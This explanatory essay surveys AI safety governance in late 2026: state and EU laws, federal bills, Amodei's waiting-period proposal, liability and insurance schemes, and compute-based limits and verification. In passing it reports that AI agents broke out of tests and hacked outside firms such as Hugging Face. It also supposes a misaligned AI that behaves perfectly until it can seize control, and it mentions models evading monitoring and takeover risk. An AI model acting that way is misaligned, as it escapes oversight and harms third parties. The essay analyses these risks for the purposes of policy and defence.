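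New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version left out that ban, which was the part that could have stopped a dangerous model from being released. Illinois has also passed a law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

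The European Union's AI Act is stronger. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must test them, reduce any "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act's text doesn't directly confront human extinction, as Druzin and colleagues complain, but the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 lists loss of control among the risks that companies should assess. A bigger gap is that the Act's duties apply to models on the European market, so they mostly don't cover a model that an American company keeps for its own research.

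That gap matters because a model can do great damage before a company releases it. It could break out during a test, as OpenAI's models did, or sabotage the research it was helping with. Spies could steal it. Companies also use their best models to build the next ones, so a release rule may apply only after the most dangerous stage.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals under discussion in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

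The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. The version introduced in July set uniform national rules on audits, risk assessments and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards. This could make a decision to block a model harder to defend, because the company could fairly ask which rule it had broken.

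Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing any advanced model. This would in effect write into law the case-by-case control that the Trump administration has exercised since June. Like FRONTIER, the Act relies on independent organisations for testing. These would have to be truly independent of the developers, or the government would repeat the FAA's mistake with Boeing.

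The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external use. The models would have to meet government standards. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a given amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. This bill comes closest to the common rule in Gan's model. The power to order emergency halts would take effect almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only 18 months after passage, which is as long as the racing companies in Gan's model take to finish.

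| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | What it could stop | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Nothing directly; it punishes broken promises and missing reports | No power to block a model |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Nothing directly | No power to block a model |
| EU AI Act | Fines possible since August 2026 | Sale of a general-purpose model in Europe | Most models used only inside a company |
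| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Models the regulator finds dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Release without approval | Licence applies at release, after a company may have used the model itself |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Internal use, release and overly fast improvement | Most measures wait 18 months |

California may overtake Congress in regulating AI. In November a report for the state recommended that California set baseline standards itself instead of leaving them to the companies, and require independent tests throughout training and use. It also recommended powers to order an immediate shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to turn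 these recommendations into law. The governor has already signed two bills that set up a system for approving outside verifiers and a public register of AI auditors.

Others want more than evaluations. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking the Senate for binding standards and mandatory checks before companies use a model internally (ARI, 2026). The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes further, proposing to start with a compulsory temporary pause on making models more capable, including unreleased ones. It argues that the US government could impose the pause with hardly any preparation. One advantage of a pause is that an agency needn't first decide what a safe model looks like.

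### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law on frontier developers. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, gives the details. Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models and could block both training runs and releases. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank examiners do. A waiting period would stop companies from immediately using a much better model to build the next one. An agency would also block models that were too capable for their safeguards. Amodei now prefers this approach to a cap on compute.

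Amodei's proposal is close to a licence to train AI models, and the company he heads would need one. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

The waiting period is the newest idea, and simple arithmetic shows how it would work. Suppose the new model does research r times as fast as the old one, and the company must wait W days before using it for that purpose. The company doesn't stand still, because it carries on with the old model. In W days the old model does work that would have taken the new one W/r days, so the real delay is

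W × (1 − 1/r).

If the new model is twice as fast at research as the last, a 90-day wait delays research by 45 days. If it is ten times as fast, the same wait delays it by 81 days. The rule therefore has little effect when AI is improving slowly and the most effect when each model is far better at research than the last, which is when people would most want to slow AI down. At Anthropic, the new model can work on safety and security during the wait, which gives that research a head start.

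Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate, and supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, and only 42 if each model were twice as fast as the last. Häggström is right that this is tiny. Six waits of 90 days would add about 18 months, a serious delay, though Gan's common rule adds 51 months to the race.

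Companies could also dodge such a rule. Parekh says the wait would apply to significantly more capable models, so a company could try to release its improvements in many steps, each too small to count. It could also quietly use a model before the wait was over. To enforce the waiting period, a regulator would need a fixed measure of capability and evaluators inside the company who could see what the models were doing.

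The gap between 14 days and 90 fits the race models well, since a company that would accept a long wait for everybody adopts a short one for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the need to balance safety against investors' demands for new models. Still, Anthropic has now slowed a little on its own, which it had not promised to do in September. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. Parekh adds that more than 100 of Anthropic's technical staff are moving to safety and security work.

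Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement, as Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day. One morning's trading proves very little, but the rise doesn't fit Venkatesh's story about the conscientious chief executive.

OpenAI also said that day that it had paused training its most capable models in September. Its leaders want shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh notes that they propose no role for government and no enforcement. Amodei's version is better, because nobody can enforce a voluntary limit on the company with the most to gain from breaking it.

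### Whether the laws have changed anything

No public evidence shows that SB 53 or the EU AI Act has made a company delay, restrict or abandon a dangerous model. The US government did make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, but it used export controls.

Companies now publish the documents that SB 53 requires, but Anthropic and OpenAI were already publishing similar ones. The law requires a company to follow its framework, but lets it rewrite the framework if it explains why. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. In Europe, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code of practice, while Meta refused. Their decisions show which companies were willing to make commitments, but not whether any of them has changed its behavior.

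OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face break-in is more encouraging, though little of it was due to SB 53. The company made the incident public even though California says it had no duty to report it. A month later, it asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The attorney general opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena for more information about the security of OpenAI's models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). A subpoena can uncover information that a disclosure law missed, but only after something has gone wrong.

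It is also early to judge these rules. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, the EU has had the power to impose fines for four months, and New York's law hasn't taken effect. Under a voluntary accord, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Even in a few years the effects will be hard to measure, because SB 53 applies in full to perhaps a dozen companies, which were not chosen at random. Levine and colleagues could compare 818 workplaces, half of them randomly selected for inspection.

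## Legal liability and insurance

A safety regulator has to work out which precautions a company should take, and nobody knows very well which ones AI requires. Liability law leaves that choice to the company and makes it pay for the harm it does to outsiders. The owners keep their company and have a financial reason to make it safer.

### How careful a company should be

By the usual economic standard, a company should keep spending on safety until the last dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm, counting harm to everyone. Suppose an AI company can run three rounds of safety tests at $1 million each. The first round would cut the expected harm by $20 million, the second by $3 million and the third by $200,000. The company should run two rounds and stop. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would work this out for itself, and no official would need to know anything about the tests.

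US accident law relies mostly on negligence, so victims win only if they prove the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off your hand and a dynamite blast that hits you with rubble. The owner and the blaster must pay because tigers and dynamite are dangerous even when handled carefully. Weil wants the law to treat frontier AI the same way.

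Strict liability seems to suit frontier AI better than negligence does. To prove negligence, a victim has to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, and for some failures nobody has invented one yet. A developer that takes every known precaution can ignore the remaining danger under a negligence rule, because it won't have to pay for the harm that results. Under strict liability it would have to pay, so it has to consider whether the model is worth releasing at all.

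### When the harm is bigger than the company

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion risks doing $100 trillion of harm. The most it can lose is $1 trillion, or 1 percent of the harm. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed companies and people that are "judgment proof", meaning that they can't pay in full what a court says they owe. They take too little care as a result.

Suppose the chance of this catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 million. Thirty days of tests would halve that chance and cost the company $300 million in lost sales. The tests would reduce the expected harm by $500 million but the company's own expected loss by only $5 million, so the company skips them.

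Liability can stop deterring further harm well short of extinction. At $10 million a life, a million deaths would come to $10 trillion in damages, ten times the value of a $1 trillion company. Weil points out in Noema that a company facing damages that large has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue, so liability would add nothing to what the owners would lose anyway.

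Companies can make themselves even harder to collect from by putting the risky work in a subsidiary with few assets. Lawmakers could make collecting easier by changing limited liability, the legal rule that stops victims from pursuing shareholders for more than their shares are worth. Until 1931, California made shareholders pay their part of a company's debts. Reviving that rule would let victims collect more than 1 percent of a $100 trillion loss, but all the shareholders in the world couldn't pay the full amount.

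### Punishing the near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making AI companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, because most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. When a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse reaches court, the company would pay for the actual harm plus punitive damages for the larger risk it took.

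A simple version of the calculation uses three numbers. Let p be the chance of the catastrophe, H the harm it would do, and q the chance of a near miss that ends in a court award. To make the company bear the whole expected cost of the catastrophe, the punitive damages D have to be

D = p × H / q.

In the example, p × H is $1 billion. If the chance of a near miss is 1 in 50, the punitive damages, D, are $50 billion, perhaps for an accident that did only $50 million of damage. The company now expects to pay $1 billion for the risk instead of $10 million. If the 30 days of tests halve the chance of a near miss as well as the chance of a catastrophe, they save the company $500 million in expected punitive damages. The tests cost $300 million, so the company runs them. Competitors that US courts can reach face the same calculation, so testing puts the company behind only those the courts can't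 reach.

The scheme works only if D is no more than the $1 trillion the company can pay, which requires near misses to be at least 100 times as likely as the catastrophe. If they are only ten times as likely, D comes to $10 trillion and the company is judgment proof again. Weil's framework therefore includes compulsory insurance, which adds the insurer's money to the company's. A February 2026 talk announcement from Harvard College describes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

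None of this is possible under current US law, which requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, as Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

### Whether near misses would do the job

Weil concedes that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate near misses without much reducing the risk of catastrophe. A company could train a model not to embarrass it in small ways, for example, without fixing the flaw that leads to a disaster. Under Weil's proposal, courts would award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. A company whose chatbot libels someone would owe no punitive damages, because a filter for libel does nothing to prevent an AI takeover, but a company whose agent copies itself onto a stranger's servers might owe enormous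 ones.

The rule is sensible, but it can't help with a catastrophe that has no smaller version. An AI system that planned to take control would have every reason to behave perfectly until it could succeed, so for that kind of misalignment q is close to zero and the formula is useless. The formula works much better for misuse and for error-prone agents, which fail often and in public.

Large punitive damages would also give companies a reason to hide incidents. OpenAI might have hesitated to announce the Hugging Face break-in if doing so could have cost it $50 billion. Weil's scheme therefore needs strict reporting laws and protection for whistleblowers, which means it could not fully replace regulation.

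Courts are another obstacle. The US Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, and in my example Weil's proposal would require a thousand times. In 2007 the Court also barred juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, who under Weil's proposal would be nearly everyone. But in 1993 the Court upheld an award of 526 times the actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage than it did. A legislature could help by writing Weil's formula into a statute, since courts tend to defer more to penalties that lawmakers have set.

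Expert estimates of the probability p differ by factors of a hundred or more, and damages rise in proportion to p. A jury that put p at 1 in a million would award $5 billion, and one that put it at 1 in 10,000 would award $500 billion. This is a bad way to set damages, but current law in effect sets p at zero, which is surely worse.

Weil says most critics doubt either that AI could cause a catastrophe or that the proposals are politically viable, and that few who accept the risk dispute the logic. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation is in place. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil replies that liability deals directly with the core problem, the risk that developers impose on others. That is true for harms a company can pay for, but van der Merwe and colleagues have the better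 argument about other harms, because a regulator can stop a model before it kills anyone and a court usually acts afterwards.

### What insurers can and can't do

Insurance can make companies safer if the insurer charges careless customers more. The economists Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied leaks from underground fuel tanks in the United States. Some states had public funds that paid for the clean-up whatever condition the tanks were in. One state closed its fund, so tank owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for old and risky tanks. Leaks fell by more than 20 percent, which meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years.

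The result depends on whether insurers can tell a safe fuel tank from an unsafe one. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. When they can't, it tends to weaken the incentive to be careful, because a company pays the same premium however reckless it is and somebody else pays for the accident. Fuel tanks leak thousands of times a year, so insurers know what to look for. They have no such record for AI catastrophes, and would have to rely on the same immature tests as a regulator.

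Nuclear power is the closest precedent. Private insurers would not cover the worst accident a reactor could have, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Each plant now has to buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every other reactor in the country have to contribute up to roughly $166 million per reactor, which makes a pool of about $16 billion. Above that, the law caps the industry's liability and leaves the rest to Congress. The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which cost the insurers about $70 million.

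The shared pool is clever because every owner loses money if somebody else's reactor melts down, so every owner wants the others to be careful. A similar pool for AI developers would give each company a stake in its rivals' safety, which the race takes away. The cap is a flaw because it leaves the public with most of the risk of a disaster on the scale of Fukushima, where the damage came to about ten times the American pool. This amounts to a hidden subsidy for the owners. An AI law with a similar cap would recreate the judgment-proof problem by statute.

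Insurers have mostly been moving away from covering AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, wrote optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. OpenAI reportedly had at most $300 million of cover for AI risks. Insurers can cope with one large loss, but a single faulty model could cause thousands of losses on the same day, and all US property and casualty insurers together have only about $1 trillion of capital.

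If the law required frontier AI developers to carry insurance that nobody would sell, it would amount to a ban. Some people would welcome that, but insurers would then decide whether frontier AI goes ahead based on how much money they could afford to lose, which has little to do with how much harm humanity could withstand.

### The law in 2026

The Trump administration prefers liability to new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better. But legal experts doubt that those laws are strong enough, and few precedents show whether the developer or the user should pay when an AI agent causes harm. The administration is therefore relying on the weakest form of liability, which is based on negligence, with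 limited punitive damages and no compulsory insurance.

Several proposals in Congress would settle who pays:

- The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Hashim and colleagues describe it. The bill's three sponsors also promise civil penalties, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
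- Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue the developers of AI agents, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents, in criminal as well as civil law, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

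All three would help the victims of ordinary accidents. But no rule about who pays can make a company pay more than it owns.

States could go further. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state law that would impose strict liability on frontier developers, let victims bring class actions, and void contracts that shift liability to others. California has moved away from liability. Its vetoed SB 1047 would have held large developers liable for catastrophic harm, but the later SB 53 does not, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* explains. The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, though Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for one. A separate EU directive making producers strictly liable for defective software is due to apply from 9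 December 2026.

Existing law faced a test in 2026, when AI models still under development broke into the computer systems of outside firms. The legal consequences so far are letters from senators, the California subpoena, a federal warning that developers must disclose and repair such incidents, and a lawsuit. A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

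The break-in looks like a clear near miss, since agents that can hack one company by accident could hack many. But an advocacy group, not Hugging Face, brought the case. Liability works only if victims sue, and a small company may not want to sue a much larger one in its own industry.

On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that several practices are unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). By the next day, the court had not ruled and no defendant had responded.

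Private plaintiffs can't win damages under that law, only court orders and the return of money they have lost. An order to stop avoids the judgment-proof problem, because a company can obey it even if it couldn't afford to pay damages. But a single state judge would have to impose the pause that Congress has not, and few judges would want to. The suit may do more good just by surviving the first motions to dismiss, since the companies might then have to hand over internal records.

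## Limits on computing power

A court or regulator that orders AI companies to slow down has to be able to tell whether they obey. Computing power, or compute, is the easiest part of AI development to check because it comes from chips, which are physical objects. Developers also need data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that a big training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Sellers can refuse to deliver chips, anyone can count chips and the operations they perform, and very few companies can make them.

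Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Private shareholders own most of each company. Limits on computing power rely on this concentration, which present-day capitalism produced through decades of specialisation and trade. Chip production would probably be less concentrated in a world of planned economies, because each bloc would want its own chip industry. Someone who wanted both to end capitalism and to limit computing power would therefore do well to start with the limits.

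Sastry and colleagues describe many possible measures, which could fit together roughly as follows. Chip makers and cloud providers would report who has the chips, perhaps to an international registry. Developers would have to report any training run above a legal threshold or ask permission for it. The government could also change the allocation of compute, for example by giving more to safety research or less to everybody. Someone would verify the reports by monitoring what the chips do. Some enforcement could be built into the chips, so that a large run couldn't start without the consent of several parties. Sastry and colleagues don't all favour these measures, and they warn that careless versions could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

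### What a threshold measures

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every parameter in use (an adjustable number inside the model) takes about two operations to make a prediction and four to learn from the error. A model that uses N parameters and trains on D tokens therefore needs about

C = 6 × N × D

operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters in use at a time. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

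The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its answers.

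An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 of these chips and costs roughly $140 million if each rents for $2 an hour. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in the same time takes a tenth as many chips and costs about $14 million. On 30 November David Sacks objected that a proposed safety cutoff of 10²⁵ would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. But a company that can spend $14 million on one training run can probably afford some safety tests.

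The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer knows before training starts whether a run will cross it, whereas nobody can test what a model can do until training is at least partly done.

### How fast a fixed threshold loses its grip

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a well-known image-recognition result fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Recent progress seems to be much faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many tests on a single scale of capability. It used three families of Meta's Llama models, each family trained with one recipe, to estimate how much capability extra compute adds, and attributed the rest of the progress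 to better algorithms. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year.

If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln r years. That is how long it takes for a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations to need only 10²⁵:

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7-fold | 4.4 years |
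| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the most efficient algorithms | 9-fold | 13 months |
| Ho and colleagues, top of their main range | 50-fold | 7 months |

In the main range given by Ho and colleagues, the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of 1 to 50. At a factor of 1, a threshold wouldn't erode at all. At the central rate, a legislature would have to halve its threshold every four and a half months to keep covering the same capability. A model that would have needed 10²⁶ operations when California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 would then need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ in December 2026, an eighth of the compute that triggers the law.

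Leading companies' models can fall below a fixed threshold even though the companies keep spending more on compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed this on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), and added that public estimates had typically been too high. Four days earlier, Sacks had put the figure for leading models at about 10²⁷.

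*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replies that the word "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more compute. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, as Nesov supposes, and algorithms have since become three times as efficient, a copycat would still need 10²⁶ operations. His point is fair, but at a sixfold yearly rate of improvement it would hold for only a few months.

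### Duties below the line

SB 53's main duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company with such a model and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework for it, but doesn't have to publish test results for its smaller models. A company that has never started training a model above that threshold has no duties under SB 53, though ordinary negligence law still applies.

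The EU's rules cover more models than SB 53 does. SB 53 would not cover a Claude model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but the EU's safety duties would apply to it in full. The European Commission can also apply those duties to a model below 10²⁵ because of its capabilities or number of users. Developers of general-purpose models below that threshold must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. The Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model is 10²³ operations.

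California's SB 53 includes a finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need new legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that (Morrison Foerster, 2025). It is supposed to look for definitions that people outside the company can verify. Training compute did poorly by that standard, since outsiders guessed wrong about Claude's. The state's November recommendations would instead set baseline standards for all AI developers. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on them in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

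### Limits on loss or capability

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Each company would promise not to train a model below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a compute threshold, this limit wouldn't weaken as algorithms improved, because a more efficient training run would reach it with less compute.

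Kaplan objects that loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss alone could therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks brings its own alignment risks. The companies also measure loss on different texts, so a single limit would not be equally strict for all of them.

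Anthropic would rather combine tests of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI does. It wants outside evaluators to take part. These measures are more closely related to the danger than compute or loss, but they are harder to measure precisely. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A company could argue for months about whether a model had crossed a capability limit, which would be much harder to do with a limit on the number of chips.

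### Auditing the whole company

Compute remains important even as training a model takes less of it. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since companies also need it for experiments and for running the AI agents that do research. This suggests limiting what a company does with all its chips instead of how much compute goes into one model.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how this could work. A company logs every job that runs on its chips, recording the type of chip, the hours used and who started the job. AI systems and people then sort the jobs into those that could make models more capable and those that couldn't. Work that helps both safety and capability counts as capability work. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says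 had nothing to do with capabilities. An outside auditor checks the result.

In one example, a company working at full speed uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 19 percent to serve customers. After a deliberate slowdown, it uses about 20 percent for capability research and 51 percent to serve customers. The slowdown might even increase the company's short-run earnings, so investors should find this kind of limit easier to accept than a pause.

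Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. A company could rent chips elsewhere and leave them out of the log, or label capability work as something else. They think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company capped at 15 percent could secretly use 21 percent, which is two fifths more than it was allowed but still far below 64 percent.

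The weakest part of these limits is deciding which computing jobs count as capability work. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, reject this rule because they think companies should be free to use their remaining compute for safety, and because letting the public use the models spreads power and information. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss actual capability work. This seems right, since companies will try to get around the rule.

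In a blog post on the same plan, the two estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year. They say the delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to set up something more durable. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic gives a snapshot of how it divides its compute and says outside evaluators will monitor such figures. This is more informative than Amodei's "substantial fraction", though no law requires Anthropic's competitors to do the same.

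### What export controls have done to China

The United States has used the chip supply chain mostly to hold China back. In October 2022 it banned sales of the best AI chips to China, and a year later it extended the ban to weaker versions that Nvidia had designed to get around it. In December 2025 President Trump partly reversed the ban by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200, a strong but older chip, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue.

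The controls left China with much less compute. In May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the capacity of the large AI computing clusters that Epoch AI could identify, and China had about 15 percent. A US official estimated that Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem than money. In December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

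But the controls didn't keep China far behind. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's weakened chips, and in January 2025 a reasoning model built on it came close to OpenAI's best public one. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls. Smuggling also helped China keep up. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

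In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful, which supports export controls. But the controls probably raise enmity, and they give China a reason to build a supply chain that no foreign government can cut off. Once China has one, the United States can no longer limit China's compute without its agreement.

### What an agreement would need

Each government would have to declare its AI chips and data centres, let the other check the list, and accept some way of finding chips that aren't on it. Both would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that chips could occasionally save a record of the model they were training. Inspectors would pick chips at random and compare their records with the training runs the country had declared.

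Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 29,000 of them for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Each randomly chosen chip has a 2.9 percent chance of being one of them, so inspecting 100 chips would have about a 95 percent chance of exposing the run (1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰). After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the same model would need only 2,900 chips. Inspecting 100 chips would then have only a 25 percent chance of exposing the run, and inspectors would have to check about a thousand to raise it back to 95 percent.

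Undeclared chips are harder to find. With cooling, 29,000 H100s draw about 40 megawatts, which satellites and electricity records might reveal. But 2,900 draw about 4 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories. Sastry and colleagues compare compute to uranium in an appendix. The comparison is helpful but limited, because the compute needed for a given AI capability falls sixfold every year, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not. An agreement based on compute would therefore have to keep lowering its limits, and would provide only temporary control.

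Trust between the United States and China is also a problem. Inspectors would want to enter data centres that do military work, and neither government will like that. Chips that stop working unless someone renews their permission would reduce the need for inspectors, but China is unlikely to accept chips that the United States could switch off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market.

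The United States and China began serious talks on AI in 2026. Axios reported in September that the United States had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit that month. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks mentioned this.

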